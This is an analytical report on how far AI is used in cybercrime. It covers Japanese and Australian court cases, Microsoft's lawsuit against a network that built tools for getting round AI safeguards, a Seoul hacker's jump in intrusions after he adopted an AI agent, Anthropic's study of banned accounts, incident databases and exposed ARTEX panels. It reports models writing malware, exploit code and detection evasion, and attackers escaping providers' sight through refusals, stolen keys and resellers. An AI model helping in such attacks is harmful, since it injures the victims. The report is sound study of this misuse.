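Hughes and colleagues disagree with Talos about safeguards. They found forum members frustrated that methods for getting round safeguards often stopped working within days, and concluded that safeguards make misuse by beginners slower and more expensive. The disagreement may come from where each team looked. People who get what they want from a model leave long logs and have little reason to complain on a forum, while those who fail ask for help. Hughes and colleagues accept that safeguards can't stop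 a motivated attacker, so the two findings are compatible if safeguards mainly discourage people who weren't trying very hard.

The researchers advise governments and companies not to panic, because they see no evidence up to mid-2026 that AI has seriously disrupted the hacking side of cybercrime. They acknowledge that they studied forums anyone can join, not private groups or the largest criminal organisations. But they argue that if AI tools worked well, somebody would have started selling them on these forums, as has happened with other criminal tools.

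That argument is good for beginners and small-time fraudsters but weaker for organised groups. Spies don't advertise their methods, and a gang with a profitable technique has good reason to keep it quiet. Criminals also don't need a market for a tool they can download for free. Attackers took up ARTEX, for example, too late for this study to capture. The forums can be full of disappointed beginners while a few capable groups steal data from dozens of organisations, as Anthropic's September 2026 report describes.

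### Teenagers, chatbots and the courts

Courts see only the attackers whom police have caught, and some of the first cases involved Japanese teenagers.

The Japan Times (2025) reports the arrest of three boys aged 14 to 16 over a scheme against the mobile company Rakuten Mobile. *Online clandestine crimes spreading among Japanese children* (The Star, 2025) reports that police believe the boys bought more than 3 billion IDs and passwords from an acquaintance on the messaging app Telegram. They allegedly used these to open and resell mobile lines. *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (Jiji Press, 2025) reports that a 17-year-old later admitted to an attack on the company behind Kaikatsu Club, a chain of internet cafes, and told investigators that he enjoyed finding flaws.

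Another boy allegedly cancelled other people's accounts on Bandai Channel, an animation streaming service. Adnkronos' *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service* (2026) reports that police identified him from communication records after the company complained.

Information Age's *Sydney man allegedly used ChatGPT in court data breach* (2026) describes the prosecution of a 40-year-old who has pleaded not guilty to four counts of accessing restricted data.

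| Case | Alleged result | ChatGPT's alleged part | Stage reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakuten Mobile, Japan | Cryptocurrency worth ¥7.5 million from resold lines | Used in a program that signed up for lines automatically | Arrests; boys admitted the allegations, according to police sources |
| Kaikatsu Club, Japan | About 7.25 million sets of membership data | Helped create the program that took the data | Arrest; boy admitted the charges |
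| Bandai Channel, Japan | 46,812 cancelled accounts | Helped create the program that cancelled them | Arrest |
| Courts website, New South Wales | Almost 9,000 sensitive documents | Wrote code for downloading them in bulk | Hearing adjourned in September 2026 |

The claims about ChatGPT come from police and prosecutors, and none is a court's finding. The 17-year-old admitted to unauthorised access and obstruction of business, but this doesn't establish that ChatGPT helped him write the program, since he could be guilty of both offences either way. Japanese family courts hear most juvenile cases in private, so the public may never learn what a judge concluded about the model's role.

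Short news reports can also be vague about the model's role. The Japan Times says the boys' program "used ChatGPT", which could mean that ChatGPT helped write the program or that the program contacted ChatGPT while it ran. The second would involve ChatGPT much more closely.

The Bandai Channel case is more informative about the attacker's skill. Jiji Press' *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service* reports that the boy began learning programming around fourth grade and found the flaw himself by studying the company's data traffic. ChatGPT then helped him write a program to exploit it. He wasn't a beginner, and his case fits the forum members' view that a model saves time for people who already know what they want to build.

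In Sydney, prosecutors want to use a defendant's conversations with ChatGPT as evidence, and they told the judge that Australian courts had not yet considered such evidence as proof of motive. The lawyers disagree mainly about what the defendant knew. His barrister indicated that he may not dispute some of the conduct, but argued that the prosecution must prove he knew he had no permission. The barrister also said he had asked ChatGPT whether what was done was unauthorised or a crime. Prosecutors could present that question as a sign of guilt, and the defence as a sign of honest uncertainty. Which interpretation is more convincing depends largely on whether he asked before or after the downloads.

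A court case is one of the few settings in which both sides can examine a user's conversations and argue about what they mean, but it is slow. Police say the downloads took place in early 2025, and they charged the defendant that April. Seventeen months later, the lawyers were still discussing more than 10,000 pages of proposed exhibits. By then people were using agents to break into whole networks, so a verdict will be of little use for understanding current attacks.

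### Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139

Companies can go to court without waiting for the police. In December 2024 Microsoft sued members of a network it calls Storm-2139 in a federal court in Virginia. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) names four people, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, as the main developers of tools for getting round the safeguards of AI services. The company alleges that members of the network used exposed customer login details to get into accounts with those services. (Such stolen access is also a business of its own.)

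The news site The Record reports that people used the altered services to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent. That was the main harm in the case, though the case is often mentioned alongside AI-assisted hacking. Microsoft doesn't need to show that a language model helped anyone break into a network. If it proves everything it alleges, the court will have established that people broke into AI accounts and misused what they found there.

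Microsoft's complaint also presents only one side's claims. The company chose whom to sue and what to include, and it left the images and prompts out of its filings to keep them from spreading further. In an American civil case, a company normally has to show only that its account is more likely than not to be true. If defendants abroad never respond, a court can rule against them without anyone contesting the evidence.

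### The Seoul arrests

On 26 October 2026, police in Seoul announced that they had caught seven people suspected of stealing 8.2 million pieces of personal information. The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) reports that the group attacked more than 90 organisations and demanded a total of 360 million won from 38 of them. The alleged ringleader, 32, is accused of offences including extortion and attempted extortion. Police have sent his case to prosecutors, but no court has ruled on it.

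A South Korean case allows a comparison between the same attacker's work with and without AI, which provider records usually lack. *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* (何, 2026) reports that the attacks began in September 2025 and that the hacker at first used an ordinary program to scan websites for weaknesses. At the end of August 2026 he began using an AI programming agent and ARTEX, and he then broke into 60 companies in 44 days.

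That leaves about 30 organisations over roughly the previous year, or between two and three a month. With AI, the rate was about 41 a month, roughly 16 times as high. Even if the police figures are somewhat inaccurate, this is some of the strongest public evidence that AI has made real attackers more effective.

A sixteenfold increase in a few weeks doesn't look like a coincidence, but the AI may account for considerably less than all of it. The hacker had another year of practice by then and may have chosen easier targets. Police may also have found more of the recent break-ins because the evidence was fresher. The hacker started using the agent and ARTEX at about the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

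Police said that one hacker had used AI to carry out an attack on a scale that would once have taken a whole hacking organisation. They arrested seven people, however, so the other six may have done some of the work.

The suspect had worked for a security company from 2019 to 2022, where he carried out simulated attacks, and he had been attacking organisations for almost a year before he started using the AI tools. The Korean press nevertheless took the case as proof that skill no longer matters. The headline of 유 (2026), *‘누구나 해킹’ 현실화… 비전공자가 AI로 개인정보 820만건 탈취*, begins with the claim that "anyone can hack" has become reality, and the article describes the suspect as a self-taught man with no IT degree. He had studied arts and sports, and he told investigators that he learned from YouTube videos and blogs.

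## Counts of cases and the misuse they miss

The police figures from Seoul suggest how much AI helped one hacker, but a single case can't show how many attackers use language models. Two collections from 2026 come closest to an overview: Anthropic's analysis of hundreds of accounts it had banned, and the public database *AI Hacking Incidents*, which lists reported attacks from many sources. A lot of misuse probably appears in neither.

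### What the banned accounts were doing

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analyse the 832 banned accounts for their employer, Anthropic. Automatic filters and human investigators had identified the accounts. The team summarised what each user had done with Claude and matched the actions to techniques in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. They found 13,873 actions and 482 different techniques, across all 14 of the catalogue's categories.

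Most users wanted help preparing an attack. Of the 832 users, 560 (67.3 per cent) used Claude to write malicious software, and 84.4 per cent used it in some way to avoid detection. Only 54 (6.5 per cent) used it for lateral movement, which is getting from the first machine in a victim's network to others. Someone who had read only Anthropic's published reports on campaigns would probably expect a much higher figure, because agents that do this are prominent in them.

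Even 6.5 per cent may be too high for misuse of Claude in general. The team chose the 832 accounts from among those Anthropic banned because they contained enough detail to map. An agent that works inside a network for a week leaves far more to map than someone who asks for one program and loses the account the same day. People whose requests look harmless, like the Dutch furniture fraudster, aren't in the sample.

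*What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) also gives the numbers behind Anthropic's view that technical skill matters less than it did. The least skilled users applied Claude to about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled to about 20. The correlation between skill and the rest of a user's risk score was 0.28, so skill accounted for only about 8 per cent of the variation (0.28² ≈ 0.08). But Claude graded the users' skill, based on what they typed and the tools they used. If it often graded them wrongly, the correlation would look weaker than it is. This may be another reason Anthropic and Talos disagree about skill.

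### How Anthropic scored the risk

Each account received a risk score between 0 and 100, made up of three parts.

| Part | Maximum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | How clear the intent is, the user's skill, links to known attackers, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 35 | How much the model could help with the harm, and how easily the user could automate it |
| Impact | 30 | Actual or possible consequences |

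Security specialists traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack that lacks one of them will fail. Guru and colleagues add them instead. Suppose someone with obvious criminal intent gets Claude to write working malware, but nobody has found a victim. The account might get 30 points for threat, 25 for vulnerability and none for impact. Multiplying these would give zero, but adding them gives 55, and Anthropic would want to know about this person. The drawback is that the score measures how worrying an account is and does not predict whether the attack will succeed.

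The study's best-known result is that the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5 per cent in the first six months to 56.1 per cent in the second. Several details suggest that the danger posed by users grew less than this increase implies.

Anthropic gave the first 11 months of its data, covering 793 accounts, to the American telecommunications company Verizon for its yearly report on data breaches. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026) says that fewer than 1 per cent of these accounts were at high or critical risk. Almost all of the rise therefore consists of accounts moving from low to medium risk.

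The average score for all 832 accounts was 46.8. If many scores lie close to the boundary between low and medium, a small general increase can move a lot of accounts across it. For example, if the scores formed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, a rise of only about 6 points in the average would produce the whole change.

What users did with Claude also changed less than the headline suggests. The median account used 16 techniques in each half of the year. Searching for valid accounts inside a victim's systems became 8.9 per cent more common and phishing 8.6 per cent less common. These changes fit Anthropic's conclusion that attackers are using AI deeper inside networks, but they are modest.

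The share of accounts at medium risk or above can also rise when the number of such accounts doesn't. For example, if 521 of the accounts came from the first half of the year and 311 from the second, shares of 33.5 and 56.1 per cent would each amount to about 175 accounts. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase. Some of the points for impact also come from Anthropic's filters, so a change in the filters could raise scores even if users behaved as before.

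On the other hand, the method probably misses some of what makes the most dangerous users dangerous. MITRE ATT&CK has entries for individual techniques but none for an agent that runs a whole attack. The Chinese group behind the espionage campaign of September 2025 got the maximum score of 100. But it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, so a count of techniques alone would not have distinguished it from them.

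### The list of reported attacks

Daniel Miessler, who writes a security newsletter, built *AI Hacking Incidents*, a list of attacks, over a few weeks in autumn 2026. He introduces it in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026), where he warns that he has surely missed some attacks and got others wrong. The list has 5 attacks for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. If reports continued at that pace, 2026 would end with about 200, two and a half times the 2025 total.

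Each attack gets a grade for how strong the evidence of AI use is. Of the 289 attacks, 146 are graded confirmed, 110 strong and 33 suspected. A case counts as confirmed if the model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attacker used AI and has evidence such as recovered conversations. Anthropic's own account of what happened on Claude is therefore enough, even if no second party has checked it, and often nobody else could.

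Judging by their titles, all five attacks from 2023 and ten of the 27 from 2024 involved cloned voices or faked faces. That leaves no language-model attacks in 2023 and at most 17 in 2024, so reported attacks using language models have grown faster than the totals have, unless the later years contain just as many fakes.

The number of cases depends partly on how a database defines one. *AI Hacking Incidents* is meant to give each operation its own entry, so the five state-linked groups that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in February 2024 became five entries, almost a fifth of that year's total. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that groups news about harm from AI. The monitor put all 832 accounts from Anthropic's study into a single incident, *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026). A database could reasonably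 count the study as 1, 832 or 13,873 cases, depending on whether it counts publications, accounts or actions.

### Breaches, with and without AI

Surveys of breaches start from victims. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches that took place between October 2024 and November 2025 at organisations in 145 countries. Almost a hundred contributors reported them, including police forces, insurers and companies that investigate break-ins. Verizon didn't separate the breaches that involved AI from those that didn't, but it compared the breaches with what the banned Claude users had wanted to do.

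Phishing made up 44 per cent of the break-in methods that users sought Claude's help with. If AI made phishing much more effective, its share of real breaches should have grown, but it stayed at 16 per cent. Verizon suggests that better-written messages may not fool more employees, although it can't measure fraud against private individuals. The breach figures are useful evidence because they don't depend on anyone recognising that AI was used. They aren't conclusive, since phishing could have grown at the same rate as other attacks.

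Software flaws made up 32 per cent of the break-in methods that users asked Claude about, and they became the most common way into real organisations, at 31 per cent of breaches. AI may have helped attackers, but they could also have benefited without it because defenders got slower at repairing flaws. In 2025 organisations fully repaired only 26 per cent of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be using, down from 38 per cent the year before, and the median time for a full repair rose from 32 to 43 days.

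Verizon also checked whether users were trying anything unusual. For each technique in the Claude data, its analysts counted the malicious programs already known to use it. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5 per cent of the observations involved a technique found in one program or none. This fits OpenAI's remark that attackers add AI to old playbooks. The counts are weak evidence about agents, because the analysts could only recognise techniques already in the catalogue.

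Other surveys do try to count attacks that used AI. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), which draws on data from 602 organisations that had suffered breaches, reports that one in four malicious breaches involved AI, a 56 per cent increase in a year. If the increase refers to the share, the share was about 16 per cent the year before. Breaches involving AI cost an average of $6 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches.

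Most of IBM's AI cases involved faked voices, faked video, or malware made or run with AI. A victim can discover that a video call was fake, but may have no way to tell that an AI agent logged in with valid credentials. The mix of cases in such a survey therefore depends partly on which uses of AI victims can notice.

ASIS International's *Attackers Increasingly Use AI To Target Trust, CrowdStrike Finds* reports that CrowdStrike, a security firm, found 89 per cent more attacks by AI-using attackers in 2025. This figure can't be compared with IBM's smaller one, because CrowdStrike counts attacks by groups that use AI and may include attacks in which they didn't use it. A long-active group can also enter the count as soon as someone catches it using a chatbot.

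### More misuse or more reporting?

Every count of published cases is the product of three quantities:

published cases = attacks that used AI × share that investigators notice × share of those that someone publishes

The number of published cases can rise even when misuse doesn't. Suppose attackers use models in 1,000 attacks a year for two years. In the first year, investigators notice 20 per cent of the attacks and publish 40 per cent of those, which gives 80 cases. In the second year, they notice a third and publish 60 per cent of those, which gives 200. These figures almost exactly match the 2025 total and the projected 2026 total in *AI Hacking Incidents*.

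People did look harder in 2026. Japanese security firms examined victims' logs specifically for signs of agents, and more companies began publishing what they found. Editors also wanted stories about AI. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. A list built from news can therefore grow just because there is more news about AI. Miessler's list may also favour recent attacks because he compiled it in late 2026 and older reports are harder to find.

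Providers can take months to publish a case, so some attacks from the last months of 2026 will presumably become public only in 2027. The total of 177 will therefore probably grow even if nobody carries out another attack.

Some of the rise must still be real. ARTEX came out in July 2026, so criminals' attacks with it could not have happened in 2025. They might have replaced attacks the same people would have made by other means, but the Seoul hacker got into far more companies after he started using it. Publicity alone also does not easily explain the change in what attackers use models for. AI did at least part of the hands-on work in 16 per cent of the listed attacks from 2025 and 45 per cent of those from 2026. Reporters prefer dramatic cases, but they did in 2025 as well, and an attack run by an agent would have been even bigger news then.

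None of this shows how much of the two-and-a-half-fold increase is real. A better measure would keep the search effort constant. For example, a company that investigates break-ins could check a random sample of 200 each year for the same signs of AI and publish the result whether or not it was interesting. Even then, the signs would have to remain equally easy to detect. MIT gives users of voluntary databases a similar warning, describing the trends in its own AI incident tracker as indicative and the sampling bias as inevitable.

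### Estimating the cases nobody has listed

Biologists often estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back, then catching more later and counting how many have marks. Researchers have used the same idea, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of hidden groups of people from overlapping lists.

Imagine two lists of AI-assisted attacks, one with 60 cases and the other with 40, and 12 cases that appear on both. The second list contains 12 of the first list's 60 cases, or 20 per cent. If it also contains 20 per cent of all the attacks that took place, its 40 cases are a fifth of the total:

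60 × 40 / 12 = 200

The two lists contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different attacks, so about 112 would be missing from both. With only 12 shared cases, chance alone makes this estimate very uncertain, and the 95 per cent range for the total number of attacks runs from roughly 120 to 265.

Such an estimate would be very useful for real attacks, but the calculation works only if being on one list doesn't change an attack's chance of being on the other. For AI-assisted attacks, being on one list sometimes raises that chance and sometimes lowers it. The table shows what the formula would give if the same two lists shared more or fewer cases while the true total stayed at 200.

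| Shared cases | Estimated total | What might cause this |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,200 | Each provider sees mostly its own model |
| 12 | 200 | The lists are independent |
| 24 | 100 | One publisher takes cases from the other |

An attack would appear in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's records only if the attacker used both companies' models. If their lists shared no cases, the formula would require division by zero, even if each company had caught every attacker on its own service. Providers also often describe a victim only as, say, a technology company, so readers may be unable to tell when two lists contain the same attack.

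News coverage has the opposite problem. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, lists articles from many outlets about the espionage campaign of September 2025, including The Record and Cybersecurity Dive, but they all stem from one announcement by Anthropic. Even an Ars Technica article about researchers who doubted the announcement adds to the number of reports. A list of cases from The Record would overlap heavily with one from Cybersecurity Dive, but this would show only that journalists read the same announcements.

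*AI Hacking Incidents* tries to allow for this by counting the independent publishers for each attack. Of its 289 attacks, 57 have two or more, 201 have one, and 31 are known only through some other incident database. The overlap would be small even if few attacks were missing from the list, because often only the provider has the records and only the victim has the logs. The small overlap is therefore weak evidence that a huge number of attacks remain unlisted, though that may well be true.

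Better lists would help. A trusted third party could compare a provider's confidential records with those of a company that investigates break-ins, since the two see the same attacks from the attacker's side and the victim's. With three or more lists, statisticians can also estimate some of the dependence between them. The method can then estimate how many attacks the lists missed by chance, but no version of it can estimate how many had practically no chance of getting onto any list, as was the case with the furniture fraud.

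### Misuse that no provider can count

Open-weight models leave the largest gap in provider records. Other evidence can still reveal their users, as it did with the Russian group APT28. But if an attacker only asks the model for advice and keeps the conversation private, there may be no evidence.

A refusal can also move misuse out of a provider's sight. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), a machine-written summary of news reports, describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to break into systems and take data. Western AI services had refused the offensive work. Their safeguards succeeded in the sense that their models didn't help. But their records might show only a few refused requests, so a count of those companies' cases would miss the attack.

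Attackers who divide their work among several models can also make the count of cases too low or too high, and an outsider can't tell which has happened. OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026), another such summary, describes hackers who reportedly used DeepSeek, Claude Code and ChatGPT and more than doubled the number of their attacks. An operation like this goes uncounted if each provider sees only a harmless-looking part of it, but is counted three times if all three ban the hackers and their totals are added together.

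When an attacker uses a stolen API key, the provider's records identify the key's owner instead of the attacker. Anthropic describes criminals who stole a company's key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain, which they broke into. A count of accounts may show one criminal with ten stolen keys as ten attackers, or as none if the provider doesn't notice the activity among the owners' ordinary requests. A banned account may also belong to a victim.

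Thefts of access to AI services can also inflate the count of attacks. At least two of the 2024 entries in *AI Hacking Incidents* are such thefts. The model was the target of these attacks, and whether the thieves or their customers then used it for hacking is a separate question, as it was in Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139.

Counts of banned accounts also miss people who use resellers. A reseller buys access from a provider and sells it to others, so requests from hundreds of customers can arrive through one account. Banning the account stops all of them, at least for a while, but the provider records only one ban. It may never learn how many customers there were, or which were attackers and which were only curious.

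These gaps probably don't affect all attackers equally. Running a capable open-weight model takes equipment and some knowledge, and well-funded groups have more of both. If careful attackers are more likely to use such a model, provider records will overrepresent careless ones, as exposed conversation logs do. Nobody has measured the size of this bias.

### Exposed control panels

Scanning the internet can reveal some AI use that otherwise goes unseen. People who run ARTEX control it through a panel, a web page on their own server, and many leave the panel where anyone can find it. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that a search covering 1 June to 24 November 2026 found 8,427 of these panels.

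In August, fewer than ten new panels appeared each week. The developer withdrew the program's code on 8 October, after security companies had linked it to attacks. From then on, between 900 and 1,300 new panels appeared each week. Other people had kept copies of the code. An English translation came out on the day of the withdrawal, and by 24 November users had copied that version alone more than 6,900 times. For *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, Cox (2026) interviewed several people who were still giving the program away.

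According to the figures, ARTEX kept spreading after its code was withdrawn. The withdrawal may not be what made it popular, because news that attackers were using the program circulated at about the same time, and that alone could have attracted both criminals and researchers.

A panel's owner could be a penetration tester, a researcher, a student or a criminal, so the number of panels is not a count of attacks. The search counted internet addresses, so it counted a panel twice if the panel moved to a new server. Half of the panels disappeared within about eight days. Some of their owners may have tried the program and lost interest, while others may have been attackers changing servers. About 4,200 panels were online in the last week of the search, which is a better guide to how many people were using ARTEX at one time than the total of 8,427.

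The count is also too low in some ways, since it leaves out everyone who protected the panel properly, which competent attackers are presumably more likely to do. An earlier scan found over 1,400 exposed copies, at least a tenth of them alongside other malicious tools, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*. The presence of those tools makes it more likely that an attacker is running the copy, but penetration testers use many of the same ones.

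Miessler's second list, which gives context for ARTEX, indexes 154 freely available AI attack tools. Investigators have seen 14 of them in real attacks. Criminals may have no interest in the other 140, or may have used them without being caught.

Even if we knew how many panels belonged to attackers, we would still need to know how many organisations each attacker had attacked. If 1 per cent of the 8,427 panels belonged to attackers, and each attacked one organisation, there would be 84 attacks. If 5 per cent did, and each attacked 20 organisations, roughly the number GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae traced to one set of servers in Japan, there would be more than 8,400. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 177 attacks for 2026 up to 17 November, across all AI tools and models. That total could include all 84 attacks, but 8,400 would mean that almost all attacks with this one program had gone unreported.
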